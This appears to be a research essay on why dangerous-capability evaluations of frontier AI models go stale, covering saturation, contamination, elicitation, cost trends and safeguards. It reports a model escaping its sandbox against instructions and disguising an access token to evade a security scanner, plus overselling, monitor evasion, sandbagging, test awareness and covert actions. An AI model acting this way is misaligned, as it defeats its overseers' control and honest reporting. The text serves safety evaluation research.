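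In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its environment blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and published its results.

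In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then disguised the token in two pieces and rejoined them when the command ran. The stated purpose in its reasoning was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. The tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and a model that stops after a few minutes never reaches the weakness that this one found in an hour. Token budgets on capability tests create the same problem. The failures also involved both capability and propensity, since the model had to be able to break out and inclined to keep trying.

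OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small number of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

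The contest was itself an internal evaluation, but it was not designed to test whether the model would stay inside its environment. Testers may therefore learn about dangerous behaviour by reading transcripts of tests they designed for other purposes.

A case of misuse shows another gap between tests and real use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against real organisations. The attackers used a model that Anthropic had already released, so they did not need to steal or retrain one. They ran it inside their own framework, which organised the work and passed tasks to the model.

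The espionage case shows that real attackers build their own scaffolds, and laboratory comparisons had already shown that scaffolds can greatly change what a model achieves. But the case does not show how much of the campaign's success depended on the scaffold, because nobody ran the same attacks with the same model in a simpler one. It also does not show what the attackers could have done without AI.

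### How often it happens

A case report proves that something can happen but not how often, because estimating frequency also requires knowing how many times the model was used without incident. One incident a month would be alarming for a model with 20 users but could be a very low rate for one with millions.

To measure how often a behaviour occurs, researchers need a sample of ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organisation where Zhang works. A model graded each session for two kinds of misconduct. In overselling, the agent makes its work sound more successful than it was. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens checks on its work without permission.

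| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In the public collection, roughly one session in 50 contained a severe case of each kind, while Transluce's own sessions had almost none. The rate therefore depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what, so a figure from one group of users may be wrong for another. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

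Rates like these are of little use for studying catastrophic misuse, which is far too rare to appear in a few thousand sessions. Researchers mostly have to rely instead on cases that companies discover and decide to publish. Those reports omit attackers who avoid detection, and developers cannot monitor people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

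## The published record: how fast evaluations go out of date

Most of what outsiders know about how evaluations age comes from documents that companies and government institutes publish. These documents show that tests go out of date when models become too good at them or too familiar with them, and that results go out of date when people can get better performance from a model than its testers did.

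### Tests that developers have retired

OpenAI used to rely partly on a private set of capture-the-flag puzzles and on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known flaws in web applications, to decide whether to rate a model High in cybersecurity. In the Astra system card, OpenAI retired both because they were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI had already rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, so tests for that level could no longer change a decision. It replaced the two tests with four public benchmarks, two internal ones and more work by experts.

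A test can stop being useful long before models reach 100%. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for High capability in biology, the ones on tacit knowledge and on errors in unpublished protocols, because they may be saturated. Astra scored 48.4% on the unpublished protocols, which leaves room for improvement but exceeds the indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score at the 80th percentile of 12 experts. Once models pass that threshold, the test can't be used to rule out High capability, and there is no agreed way to tell what a further rise from 50% to 60% would mean for risk.

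OpenAI also retired two biology tests on which Astra scored far below the threshold. One was the protein test with the leaked "single_true" label. In the other, a model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Astra beat a freely available design tool 11.27% of the time, against a threshold of 90%.

The DNA test's scores came from another AI system, BPNet, which predicts how strongly a sequence will bind, and nobody checked the designs in a laboratory. OpenAI expected that as models improved, it would become harder to tell real biological skill from imitation of BPNet's mistakes. The tests that replaced the DNA test use laboratory measurements.

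Replacing tests makes it harder to follow progress over time. Between the system cards for Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench, which raised scores slightly. Its figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models. Anyone comparing scores across system cards therefore cannot be sure how much of an increase came from improvements in the models.

Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, so that level can still distinguish a more capable model from these two.

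### When a developer runs out of tests

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous research were saturated by then. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

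METR found that the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether every respondent put the chance at 40% or at 1%. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the ability out. After its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR already doubted that people judge such effects accurately.

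Anthropic had written that none of the 16 people surveyed believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) learned from correspondence with the company that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also objected to Anthropic's inference from the survey, arguing that AI progress could speed up dangerously without full automation if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

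METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. Public use provides reassuring evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer cannot have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

The review also shows how quickly an assessment can fall behind the models. METR began work on March 6 and published on May 8. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced on April 7.

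By August, Anthropic's concern had become a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI began to speed it up, SiliconANGLE reports. The company did not think this had happened and still rated the risk from automated research as low. But it was less confident in that judgement than before, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Webull.

The company's lower confidence means that it now relies less on measurements and more on judgements, which are harder for outsiders to check. Lower confidence is not evidence that the danger already exists.

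### Contamination

A test also loses value when its answers get into a model's training data, and ExploitBench shows how hard it is to measure the effect of this contamination. For each of the benchmark's 41 known browser flaws, the model can earn up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the target. Testers combine the flags from five attempts, and one complete success earns all 16.

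Astra earned its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but in one task it used a flaw memorized in training instead of the one it had been given. OpenAI's second set contains only flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores for both sets.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
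| ExploitBench, older flaws | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The drop from 100% to 39% should not be attributed entirely to memory. OpenAI describes the results on the newer set as rates of full code execution, which give no credit for partial progress. A model that earned eight flags on every flaw would score 50% by the older measure and zero by the newer one. The number of attempts may also matter. If 39% is the success rate for single attempts, a model with that rate on every flaw would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.61^5). The newer flaws may also be harder. To isolate the effect of memory, testers would have to score both sets the same way and match them for difficulty.

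The newer set shows more clearly how the two models compare. Astra scored seven times as high as Sol on the newer flaws, but only about 1.3 times as high on the older ones, because its score could not go above 100%.

Whether remembered exploits should count depends on the threat. Many organisations are slow to install security updates, so a model that remembers published flaws can help criminals attack them. But OpenAI's Critical threshold includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, and a remembered exploit is not evidence of that ability.

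A new set of flaws also goes out of date quickly. The next model's training data may include everything published about the flaws of summer 2026, in which case testers will need newer ones.

### Training toward a test

Scores can rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure even if no answer leaks. Suppose a developer wants its model to do better at exploiting flaws in browsers:

1. It builds thousands of training tasks of the same kind as the test, with similar software, tools and automatic grading, but different flaws.
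2. Training rewards success on these tasks. The model becomes better at hacking, but it also learns habits that suit the format, such as which tool to try first and what the grader accepts.
3. The developer compares several versions of the model on the test and keeps the one with the highest score.

Picking the version with the highest score inflates the reported result even if training does not. If 20 versions are equally capable and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score will on average be 5.6 points above the versions' true level.

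A model trained this way might improve from 40% to 80% on browser flaws and only from 40% to 45% on other targets. The browser test, which was a fair guide to the model's general hacking ability before the training, would then overstate it. Testing the model on new browser flaws would not reveal the problem, because the model would be good at those too, so testers need a different kind of task.

On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. This suggests that Astra improved at more than writing browser exploits, though a developer could train for this format too.

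Testers can also draw part of a test from a source that was not used in training. When OpenAI measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The same method would work for a capability test if testers withheld a whole type of task from training.

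Developers have mixed incentives because a high cyber score can trigger costly safeguards but also helps to sell the model. OpenAI listed Astra's perfect ExploitBench score among the model's achievements at launch. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) notes that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns of developers optimising for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some evaluations itself partly to limit this problem.

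### How long a test lasts

AISI's time-horizon estimates give a rough idea of how quickly cyber tests become too easy. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new, faster trend.

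The difference between these estimates is larger than it may look. Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8-fold in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing 5.9-fold. If d is the doubling time, h is the best model's current time horizon and H is the length of the longest task in the test, the horizon will reach the longest task after about

d × log₂(H/h)

Suppose the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and the best model has a horizon of 1.5 hours. The horizon must double three times to reach 12 hours, which takes 24 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one. Making the longest task twice as long adds only one more doubling.

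The estimates are based on few models and few long tasks, and the token cap shortens the horizons. Still, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated from METR's data that horizons on software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months.

AISI's simulated networks became too easy even faster than these figures suggest. When Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, AISI warned that networks without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

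AISI responded with a harder network called Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It has separate areas for corporate systems, administration and research, and its machines have automated protection. The builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

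On December 1, AISI announced that two models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulation's research area in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished. An unrelated fault ended GPT-6 Astra's other run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

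The test does not show that the models could break into a well-defended company. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. According to Help Net Security, AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching for intruders. But Sol failed under the same conditions, so these weaknesses alone do not explain the newer models' success.

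The two newest models already succeed in every run of Zero Energy, so the test can no longer separate them by success rate. With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs show only that the true rate is above 78%, and 11 in 11 that it is above 76%. The models still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Recording the cost of each success can therefore keep a test useful for comparing models after they all pass it, though the test can no longer rule out the ability it measures.

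Some biology tests have aged more slowly. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 on the test of whether altered viral shells package successfully. On the coronavirus test, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.42 and Sol 0.43. SecureBio found little difference between them on its test of knowledge about human pathogens. A fixed schedule for replacing tests would therefore be too slow for cybersecurity or needlessly fast for parts of biology.

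### Why results for an old model expire

A low score applies only to the tools and budget used in the test, and scaffolds keep improving after a model's release. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work when its context window fills up. Codex had previously relied on repeated summaries. OpenAI planned to make the new feature the default for Astra within weeks, so a test of long tasks that used the original default would soon have measured performance in a set-up that most users no longer had.

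A model can also change while keeping its name. AISI's higher scores for Mythos Preview in May came from a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. Evaluators therefore need to report exactly which version they tested.

Cheaper computation also weakens old results, because ruling out a capability often depends on what an attacker can afford. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attempt that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found costs fell 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, an easier set of problems.

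| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a $10,000 attempt after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $3,100 | $960 |
| 13-fold | $770 | $59 |
| 24.5-fold | $410 | $17 |

In Irregular's example of a task that remained unsolved after $10,000 of attempts, a 13-fold fall in costs would likewise reduce the lower limit on the expected cost per success from about $3,300 to about $250.

These estimates track the cheapest way to reach a given score, which is often a newer model, so they do not mean that an old model becomes 13 times cheaper to run each year. An old model gets cheaper only as hardware, software and the developer's prices improve. The estimates are therefore better for predicting when people with little money will be able to afford an ability than for updating one model's result. They also come from ordinary benchmarks, and costs may fall at a different rate for dangerous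 tasks. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a success was 2.6 times lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the two models less than three months apart.

Another assumption behind old results, that the developer oversees how a model is used, doesn't hold for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models were also much cheaper to run. Epoch AI similarly found that models small enough for a home computer trail the best models by a year or less on several general measures.

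If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, abilities first seen in a closed model in April 2026 would be available without restrictions between August and November. But AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Research that tests outdated models

Results can also be out of date when they first appear. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

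The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points by which Claude Opus 4.5 outscores the older and smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year. About 9% of papers from 2025 tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, a model from the first generation of ChatGPT.

The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers do not say when testing took place. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it happened 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The models were behind under every assumed delay from zero to a year, with median lags between 3.83 and 14.84 points.

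Few papers described their set-up well enough for a reader to judge what a stronger test might have found. Among papers with accessible full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A reader could easily mistake a finding about one old model without tools for a finding about what AI can do.

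Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. They also found no reliable sign that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Their sample does not cover dangerous-capability evaluations, which developers and government institutes usually run on new models. Their findings are relevant to those evaluations when evaluators or officials rely on academic papers to judge what current models can do.

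### What company documents leave out

Company documents are the best public record of how dangerous-capability tests go out of date, but companies choose what to include. Outsiders can examine OpenAI's reasons when it announces that it has retired a test, but they may not know whether a test was faulty, saturated or inconvenient if a developer stops reporting it without announcing it. They therefore cannot tell from the published retirements what share of all tests has gone out of date.

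Even outside reviews depend on the developer. METR needed unpublished material from Anthropic, including details of the survey, to discover that one respondent had not answered the main question. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. It did not do so or remove anything, but the public might not learn of a review that a company had blocked. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report had no external review. That report also covered events only up to July 15, so its information was about a month old when it appeared.

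Developers may also be disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies reveal about their models. The index covers far more than dangerous-capability tests, so the fall does not prove that companies are hiding those results. But less disclosure makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an old result still holds, because they need to know which version of the model the company tested, with what scaffold and how much computation.

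## How evaluations can be designed to fail less often

Better design can prevent many of the failures described so far, but each remedy adds expense, takes time or makes the evaluation less realistic. Researchers have tested some remedies in isolation, but few as part of a complete evaluation.

### Bringing out more of the model's ability

Testers should begin by describing the attacker they are worried about. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares attackers by their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them. Testers can then check that their own methods are at least as strong as the attacker's. Developers do not always make this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer 50% on this point because its policy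 listed elicitation methods without linking them to what an attacker could do.

METR (2024) published a detailed procedure for eliciting a model's capabilities. Testers improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then measure it on a separate test set. They sort failures by how easily someone else could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (a simple fix works on almost any task) | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
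| Real (no obvious fix) | The model reasons wrongly about a hard technical point | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let remaining failures stand |
| Trade-off (a fix for one task may harm others) | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or improve it in practice and let the rest stand |

METR classes refusals as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Counting a spurious failure as a success is reasonable because an attacker could make the same fix with little effort. But testers may class a real failure as spurious and so overstate the model's ability.

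An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check how the testers classified each failure. The testers also state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and a second team can check that claim by trying to find one.

METR also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability the testers know. But when METR published the guidelines, it called them informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. The wider protocol was meant to take a small team about a month and cost a few million dollars.

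Testers should try several scaffolds, including the one customers will use, because the best scaffold for one model can work poorly for another. METR's rule is to report the best-performing version. AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and record what did not work, so other teams don't repeat it.

The version of the model matters too. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates how much danger a model's safeguards are holding back, using the formula

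effective dangerous capability = share of harmful requests answered × accuracy on a proxy test

If a model answers 5% of harmful requests and scores 70% on the proxy test, its effective capability is 3.5%. If removing the safeguards raises the share answered to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the figure becomes 66.5%. The difference of 63 percentage points is the safety gap. Multiplying the two measurements gives only a rough estimate, because they come from different questions and a model may be less accurate on the harmful ones. But the example shows why a test of the released version is a poor guide to an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

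Fine-tuning on correct answers can recover an ability that a model hides, provided the training covers the right tasks. Redwood Research describes a developer who trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is one of the five used for testing, the training may never correct the sandbagging. Training on tasks more similar to the one that matters reduces this risk.

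### How much computation and how many attempts

METR (2024) suggests a computing budget of at least twice what a person would charge for the task. For a task that takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, the budget would be at least $4,000, enough to buy about 1.7 billion tokens at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. That is far more than most tests allow, but not absurd. AISI cites a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing software, and made progress that earlier models could not.

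AISI is working on a rule it calls the minimum informative budget, which uses less compute. Testers raise the token budget until the model stops reaching new tasks, then treat further computation as unlikely to change the result. This distinguishes a model that lacks the ability from one that ran out of tokens. However, a plateau in one scaffold may disappear in another, and testers can confirm a plateau only by running the model beyond it. AISI is trying to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, but has not yet shown that such forecasts are reliable enough to rule out a capability.

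The number of attempts needed also depends on the purpose. To compare open and closed models, AISI used 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but five failures on a single task are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. When a safety decision depends on a model staying below a threshold, METR's protocol requires testers to repeat the whole set of tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. Testers must also correct for checking the results as they go, since stopping as soon as the results look favourable would bias the estimate.

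### Leaving a safety margin

Even a thorough test misses later improvements. METR's approach is to adjust the measured score for expected gains before comparing it with the threshold. If the danger begins at score T, and better methods could multiply the score by g before the next test, the developer should act when the score reaches T/g.

Suppose a developer considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous. If it expects better scaffolds to triple the horizon, it should act when the measured horizon reaches about 13 hours. If it tested with a small token budget, it needs a larger margin. Raising the token budget in AISI's tests from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied some cyber horizons by six or seven, and a margin of that size would lower the trigger to about six hours. Testing with the larger budget is better than guessing its effect, so the margin should cover only gains that testers cannot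 measure yet.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose g, because the effect of a better scaffold varies so much from task to task. In 2024, METR offered only one deliberately cautious figure. It thought a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even after a fourfold increase in training. Recent models have horizons far longer than one hour. Too large a margin is also a problem, because it brings in restrictions before they are needed.

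### Making tests harder to game

Keeping the test tasks private makes it harder to train a model on the answers. METR adds a check on the testers. Fixing bugs and rerunning spurious failures should raise a score or leave it unchanged, so if these corrections lower it substantially, someone may be gaming the evaluation.

Isolation keeps a model from looking up published answers or harming real people. After its agents acted against real people in July 2026, AISI decided to require testers to justify internet access each time. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules. An isolated sandbox can still reveal who is running the test. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of an operator, despite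 countermeasures. A model that can identify a testing institute as its host can easily infer that it is being tested.

The main drawback of isolation is that it makes a test less realistic, since attackers can download tools and look things up. Zero Energy suggests that strong models can manage without internet access. Mathur reports that AISI ran the test with the internet off, and both Astra models still succeeded. According to Help Net Security, the models built or repaired the tools they needed. A weaker model might have failed because it couldn't download a tool, so testers should install the tools an attacker would download.

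Reviewing transcripts catches some of the cheating that isolation does not prevent. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding first what the review is for. A search for a rare and dangerous act should miss as little as possible, because people can check the few transcripts it flags by hand. A review meant to correct a score also has to limit false alarms. The transcripts must include the full instructions, or a reviewer cannot tell whether an action broke the rules.

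The reviewers then write a rubric that defines the behaviour, and compare an AI grader's labels with human judgements on transcripts they did not use to write it. Finally, they check how often the behaviour occurred in successful runs, because cheating in failed runs does not inflate a score. Testers should also decide before the test whether a successful cheat will count as a failure, and publish the results of counting it in other ways, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

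One objection to reviewing transcripts is that AI graders make mistakes and long transcripts are expensive to read. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out the task, and that testers often learn more from a few careful readings than from extra runs. This is persuasive for visible behaviour, but not for hidden sandbagging.

Tasks drawn from real use are harder to train for, and success on them is easier to interpret. Irregular's FrontierCyber, for example, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaw. But nobody knows in advance whether a target has a flaw the model could find, so a failure may reflect the target rather than the model's ability. Difficulty is also hard to predict. Sol did slightly better on the challenges labelled hard than on those labelled easy. When a model finds a real flaw, the testers have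 to report it to the product's maker and keep the details secret.

### Keeping tests current

If a task is based on events after a model's training data ended, as with OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws, the answer cannot be in that data. However, testers have to replace these tasks for each new model.

Testers also need harder tasks in reserve, but it is hard to predict how long these will last. AISI found this when two models solved Zero Energy, a test network, sooner than expected. It plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly and to start models both inside and outside the network. If a model succeeds only when it starts inside, testers will know that getting in was the obstacle.

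Developers also need rules for retiring tests. METR warned in 2024 that a developer whose model crosses a threshold will be under pressure to design a new test with a more convenient result. A developer can limit this by naming the replacement before the old test saturates and running both tests on the same model, so that outsiders can see how the scores correspond. Independent experts should examine the new test before anyone relies on it, though a fast release schedule may not allow time for this.

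### A worked example: a cyber evaluation

The following evaluation is invented, but it uses the methods above and computing prices from Zero Energy. A developer plans to release a new model on its own servers and wants to know whether criminals could use the model to take over a company's network. The criminals it has in mind are competent programmers without specialist hacking skills. They cannot obtain the model's weights and can spend $2,000 on computing for each target.

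The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model would give this group a 20% chance of success per target. To leave a margin for better scaffolds, the testers set out to show that the chance is below 10%. They say in the report that halving the figure is a judgement.

They prepare 60 private short tasks and two simulated networks, all built after the model's training data ended. A human expert completes both networks to confirm that both can be solved. An older model known to be able to solve the easier network serves as a positive control, so if it fails, the set-up is faulty. The networks have no internet connection, but the agent's machine contains the usual tools.

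The testers try the product's own scaffold, a public one and one they built. They run each with a helpful-only model and with a copy fine-tuned on solutions to practice tasks. After they fix the spurious failures, the fine-tuned copy in their own scaffold does best on the practice tasks, so they use that combination for the main test. The criminals could not fine-tune the model, so this test errs on the side of overstating what they could do. The testers also do a smaller set of runs in the product's scaffold to estimate what someone with ordinary access could do.

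Next they look for the budget at which the results level off. A task counts as within reach if the model solves it in at least two attempts.

| Token budget | Cost per run | Short tasks within reach (of 60) | Furthest step on the harder network (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $23 | 38 | 7 |
| 50 million | $115 | 47 | 12 |
| 200 million | $460 | 51 | 16 |
| 800 million | $1,840 | 51 | 16 |

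Both measures are still rising at 50 million tokens. Neither changes between 200 million and 800 million, so the testers choose 200 million for most runs. By then the model has solved the easier network several times, and the testers can use only the harder one to rule out the capability.

The group's $2,000 pays for four runs of 200 million tokens. The chance of at least one success in four runs is below 10% only if the success rate per run is below 2.6%, since 1 − 0.9^(1/4) = 0.026. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 114 failures in a row and costs about $52,000. The group could also spend the money on a single run of 800 million tokens. Ruling out a 10% chance of success in that run takes 29 failures in a row and another $53,000. The calculation assumes independent runs, so the testers also check that the failures do not share a cause such as a broken tool.

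Reviewers find no run in the transcripts that took over the harder network by a permitted route. But in two of the 114 shorter runs, the agent got the final password by breaking into the software that runs the simulation. The rules written beforehand count this as a failure and require a separate report. If the two runs counted as successes, the upper limit on the chance of success would rise from 2.6% to 5.4% per run. Over four runs, it would be 20%, which is the policy's threshold. The testers therefore check whether a real company would have the same weakness. They find that it would not, because that software exists only in the simulation, so they keep the original count and publish both figures.

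The result could then read:

> The model did not take over the harder simulated network by a permitted route in 114 runs of 200 million tokens or 29 runs of 800 million. With 95% confidence, an agent working alone in the testers' best scaffold, with $2,000 of computing, has less than a 10% chance of taking over this network. The model can take over the easier network, and it twice broke into the software running the simulation. These results do not rule out success with human guidance, a better scaffold or stolen weights, or against other kinds of network. They hold only if the model did not sandbag in a way that fine-tuning failed to correct.

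A report of success also needs to state the limits of the test. Irregular reported that Astra ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but added that the browser's content sandbox was off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. AISI noted that Zero Energy used security updates from before September 2026 and had no cloud services, which most organisations use. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it perhaps likely that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks unaided.

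### Better access, stronger safeguards or tests in the open

Evaluators disagree about how much to invest in rule-outs like this one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers could still make rigorous claims if they could see and change more of the model. It asks for access to the model's unedited written reasoning and internal activity, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also argues that if a developer can suppress a model's recognition of tests, outside testers should have an equivalent tool. They should generally get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

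The best evidence for this comes from experiments that require more than ordinary access. When Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning, removing statements about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them in another comparison lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning alone is becoming less informative. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor.

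These experiments are about propensity, and Apollo's case is mainly about loss of control. For dangerous capabilities, permission to fine-tune would probably help most, because fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities so well. But even with full access to Astra, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft, so Apollo suggests protected, isolated facilities, though it leaves their technical details to further research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share.

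The same document concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". One can therefore argue that developers should assume a leading model has the dangerous ability and show that safeguards and monitoring would prevent its use, instead of trying to prove that the model lacks it. The strongest argument for this approach is that it still works after a model crosses the threshold, when no sound test could find it incapable. OpenAI took this approach with Astra. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and that the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

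Safeguards also need testing, and the tests have the same weakness as capability evaluations: an attack may fail only because the testers did not find a better one. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produced jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers can also retry. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten requests would give a 59% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are not independent and monitoring may stop the user first. Safeguards on a developer's servers offer no protection once someone has the model's weights. If evaluations could never rule out a dangerous capability, a developer would have to put the strictest protections on every model or decide which models need them without evidence.

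O'Brien recommends both better access for independent testers and stronger safeguards after release. This seems the more defensible position, because ruling out even a narrow set of capabilities can still show that a weaker model does not need the protections a stronger one does. For the most capable models in cybersecurity, though, the case for safety now has to rest mainly on the safeguards.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluations in which testers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and closely examine what it did. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a login check that only a human can pass. The aim is to find the best an agent can do under favourable conditions, as a warning of what may soon be common.

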